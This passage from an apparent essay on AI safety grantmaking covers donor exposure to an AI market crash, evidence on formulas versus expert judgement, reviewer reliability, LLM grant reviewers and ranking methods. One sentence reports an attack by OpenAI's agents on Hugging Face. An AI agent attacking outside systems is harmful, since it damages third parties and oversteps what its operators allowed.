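Waiting also exposes donors to a crash in the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading ones lose about 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's largest donor, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, one crash could reduce what the field's funders can give, just as one cause can make two research projects fail.

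If a crash cut the field's spending from $3 billion to $600 million, each remaining dollar would be worth five times as much under the same assumption. A donor who had moved $10 million out of AI shares would still have all of it, while one who had kept the shares would have $2 million. Another of Chen's commenters thinks this may not matter, because funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is plausible if slower progress causes the crash, but a price war or a court ruling could also eliminate the companies' profits while their models keep improving.

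The dependence on AI wealth also affects which projects should get money first. Stan points out that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to help investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. If independent groups that scrutinize AI companies rely on fortunes made from those companies, they may lose their funding just when the companies are under the most pressure to cut costs on safety. A donor whose money comes from elsewhere can do unusual good by supporting these groups and promising them several years of funding.

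## Do structured methods choose better than unaided judgement?

Using swing weights or the S-process takes staff time. That time is well spent only if the projects a funder chooses this way do more good than the ones she would have picked by reading the proposals and trusting her judgement. No one seems to have directly tested this in AI safety, so most of the evidence comes from university admissions, hiring, medicine and ordinary science funding.

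### What a good test would need

In a good test, two teams would rank the same applications, one with a structured method and one without. Where they disagreed, a coin toss would decide whose choice got the money. Some years later, people who didn't know which team had backed which project would judge the results.

Suppose 50% of the unaided team's picks succeed and 60% of the structured team's do, a large improvement. The funder would need almost 400 grants from each team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. AISI's Alignment Project shortlisted only 101 applications in its first round.

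Success is also hard to judge. If a developer's next model turns out to be easy to control, the cause could be an interpretability grant, better training or luck, and evaluators may not know which until ten years after the grant. They therefore use earlier results, such as whether a project published anything, but a project can publish without making anyone safer.

### Looking back at safety grants

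*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is one of the few public attempts to look back at past grants. It covers two rounds from a fund that supports AI safety and other work on the long-term future. Sempere worked alone, at least two years after the grants, and relied mostly on brief searches of Google and two online forums.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
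| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% if the six unknown cases count as failures and 65% if they are excluded. Sempere doubted that all six were failures, because some grantees he followed up with had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also skipped five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

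Even for the clear successes, these verdicts are far from measuring safety. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but thought its value probably depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or caused some wider change. He couldn't measure these effects.

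The review can't show whether the fund chose well, because it doesn't cover the applicants the fund rejected. A fund that makes risky bets should also expect many of them to fail. Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. Either a formula or a grantmaker could use that cue.

He kept most of his assessments private because a mistaken public verdict could hurt the grantee. Another grantmaker has since written that their team commissioned retrospective evaluations but was unhappy with the results.

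### Simple formulas against expert judges

The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared judges with formulas in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). His simplest formula put each piece of information on a common scale and added the pieces with equal weights. These are the correlations between the predictions and what actually happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

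| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the last row, an admissions committee did much worse than a plain sum of test scores, earlier grades and the quality of the applicant's college. Fitted weights beat equal weights only for the patients, where 861 cases were available for fitting. When there are few past cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in those cases.

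Later reviews found a smaller but consistent advantage for formulas. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In hiring, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) found that the correlation between employers' assessments of candidates and later job performance rose from 0.28 to 0.44 when employers combined the same information by formula instead of by judgement.

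This evidence applies best to one part of a safety funder's problem, estimating whether a project will succeed. She could score the team's record, the plan and the feasibility separately, then add the scores. But the researchers in these studies knew which cues to include in their formulas because they could check outcomes across many similar cases, while a safety funder has to guess which cues matter.

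The studies give much less support to equal weights on different benefits, because Dawes used weights to predict a single outcome. The weights a funder puts on reducing misuse and reducing loss of control express what the funder values, and no outcome could show that they are wrong.

Weights also matter more when criteria are negatively correlated, as in the invented example, where the scores for loss of control and misuse correlate at −0.96. Suppose two criteria have the same spread, and one funder weights them 75 to 25 while another weights them equally. If the criteria correlate at 0.5, the two funders' totals correlate at 0.96, so the weights hardly matter. If the criteria correlate at −0.9, the totals correlate at only 0.42.

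### How far reviewers agree

A formula needs scores, and in grant review the scores come from reviewers who often disagree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers of the same application, and the outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

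The applications were all fairly strong, however. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded some at once and the others after revision. Reviewers may still be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports that, regardless of expertise, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether funding was deserved for 81% to 82% of weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the strongest.

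Discussion can hide how unreliable reviewers' scores are. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel had reached its own consensus, so a committee's agreement on scores isn't a sign that the scores are right.

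More raters help, and a standard formula gives the size of the effect. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's score, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier values of *r* from 0.17 to 0.37. At those values, a funder needs 6 to 15 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good. At the Austrian Science Fund's value of 0.26, three reviewers reach only 0.51. If AI safety specialists agree about as well as those reviewers, scores for the areas with three ratings in O'Brien and colleagues' survey are about half noise.

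Hesselberg and colleagues' own data cover 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders, where average scores had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from individual reviewers' stable habits, while 24% came from differences between applications. Training or replacing harsh reviewers would therefore help little. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help more, but only slightly. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed a little more than ordinary panel members, which is a concern for a field that relies on small groups of specialists.

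### Whether review scores predict results

Whether reviewers' scores predict results matters more than whether reviewers agree, because they can agree and still be wrong. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar backgrounds, grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

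Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because agencies now rarely fund anything below that. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant from the more-cited half is paired with one from the less-cited half, the scores rank the two correctly 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

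The two results conflict less than they seem. The average grant in Li and Agha's data had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 15% is about 44 citations, which matters across thousands of grants but is small compared with the differences between individual grants. On these figures, scores would explain roughly 0.6% of the variation, close to what Fang and colleagues found. Reviewers' scores are somewhat informative, but not enough to choose reliably between two good proposals.

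*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that panels may recognise the top 2% of proposals and the weak ones but see little difference among those in between. It adds that even their apparent success at the top could reflect fame, since well-known scientists attract citations anyway. Fang and colleagues would let reviewers pick the top 20% and then choose among those by lottery or by the agency's priorities.

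For AI safety, this supports using review to reject weak applications and distrusting the exact order of the finalists. But citations measure attention from other scientists, and a safety project can be widely cited without reducing any risk. Both analyses also cover only funded grants, so they can't show how the rejected applications would have done if funded.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could supply the extra ratings cheaply. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six AI models score 2,267 British applications from 2023. The best results came from averaging ten scores per application from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model small enough to run offline. The resulting ranking had a mean correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final funding panels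 was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between members.

If the average human score is correct, the model would pick the better of two proposals 57% to 61% of the time. It saw only two sections of each application, which probably lowered its accuracy, and today's best models are far more capable. However, confidential applications often can't be sent to those models, and the researchers had to work in a secure environment without internet access.

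Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested similar models on 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994. The highest correlation with the experts' scores was 0.33, using only titles and summaries. With the full text, the same model's correlation was only 0.24, so it may have been responding more to fashionable topics or methods than to the quality of the plan. The experts' scores are also a doubtful target, because an earlier analysis of the same competition found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores.

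Planting errors in proposals avoids that problem because the right answer is known. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, damaged six British proposals in 42 ways, for example by inflating a budget or making a timetable unrealistic. An AI reviewer that read the proposals section by section found more of the flaws than one that read everything at once. A council of five simulated experts cost much more to run and did no better than the reviewer that read everything at once. All the systems easily spotted poor alignment but missed most clarity problems, and their comments focused more on compliance than on the proposal as a whole.

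These results support giving AI reviewers a limited role, such as checking proposals for missing pieces. The Spanish foundation La Caixa already uses a model to flag weak proposals, but rejects them early only if two human reviewers agree. None of the tests involved AI safety, where a model might also have to judge research on how to control models like itself.

### When structured methods disagree

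A funder who uses a structured method has to choose which one, and different methods can rank the same projects differently. The table shows the results of applying four methods to the invented scores, first with equal weights and then with the funder's swing weights. The weighted product method raises each of a project's scores to the power of its weight, then multiplies the results. TOPSIS ranks projects by how close they are to an imaginary project with the best score in every column and how far they are from one with the worst.

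| Method | Order with equal weights | Order with swing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | interpretability, evaluations, fellowship, weight security | evaluations, weight security, fellowship, interpretability |
| Weighted product | evaluations, fellowship, interpretability, weight security | evaluations, fellowship, weight security, interpretability |
| TOPSIS | interpretability, evaluations, fellowship, weight security | evaluations, weight security, fellowship, interpretability |
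| PROMETHEE II | interpretability, evaluations, fellowship, weight security | evaluations, weight security, then a tie |

With equal weights, three of the four methods rank interpretability first. The weighted product ranks evaluations first, because multiplying the scores gives more influence to interpretability's low score of 10 on misuse. With swing weights, all four methods rank evaluations first. Since the weights change the winner under three of the methods, this funder should spend more time on her weights than on choosing among these methods.

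Stelios Zanakis and colleagues (1998) simulated eight methods and found that the methods' final rankings differed more when there were more options. ELECTRE's rankings differed most from those of a weighted sum, although the two sets of rankings were closer on the top option.

Such comparisons can't show which method is right. In 1989, Evangelos Triantaphyllou and Stuart Mann used each of four methods to decide which of the four was best, and the result was always a method other than the one they were using. Running several methods is still a useful check. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) apply five methods and four sets of weights to a simulated hospital's choice among ten AI diagnostic tools.

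### The case for expert judgement

Experts can use facts that scoring forms don't cover. For example, a grantmaker who learns that a project's lead researcher has just resigned should ignore a high score for the team. But Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and usually end up less accurate than the formula alone.

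Experience alone doesn't make unaided judgement reliable. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions only when their environment is regular enough and they get feedback on their mistakes. Chess players and firefighters work under these conditions, but AI safety grantmakers mostly don't. The same lack of feedback also makes it hard to build a good formula.

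The most detailed public criticism of the main AI safety funders' methods comes from the head of a Washington advocacy group that suspended its work in 2025 after those funders had turned it down. He complains that the rejections included no scores or benchmarks, and suspects that grantmakers with research backgrounds favour research over advocacy without noticing. He wants funders to publish their criteria, score applications on each, and explain in writing whenever they overrule the total. His model is public funding for homelessness services, where a programme earns points for results such as enrolling clients in health insurance.

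Some grantmakers disagree. One told him that explicit targets encourage gaming, since an advocacy group could fill its calendar with pointless meetings in Congress. He replied that funders can score the quality of the meetings too. Another said his fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it has no universal criteria. A third once liked the idea of counting "micro-dooms" (one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe), but now thinks correct estimates are so difficult that funders mostly have to rely on qualitative best guesses.

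The critic has an obvious interest in the dispute, but he makes a strong case for written reasons, because without them neither applicants nor the funder can check a decision. His case that scoring by points would lead to better grants is weaker. Homelessness services produce results that officials can count within a year, but most safety projects don't. An experiment with 412 scientists also found low agreement on every part of the NIH's official scoring rubric. The criticism fits technical research less well too, since Open Philanthropy published detailed criteria for its $40 million call for proposals.

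A fund could test part of this dispute within a single round. It could give the same 30 applications to four panels, two with a rubric and two without, and ask each panel to choose ten without consulting the others. Two panels choosing at random would share about three choices. If the two panels with the rubric share seven and the two without it share four, the rubric has probably made decisions more consistent, but the fund would still have to wait for the projects' results to learn whether it made them better.
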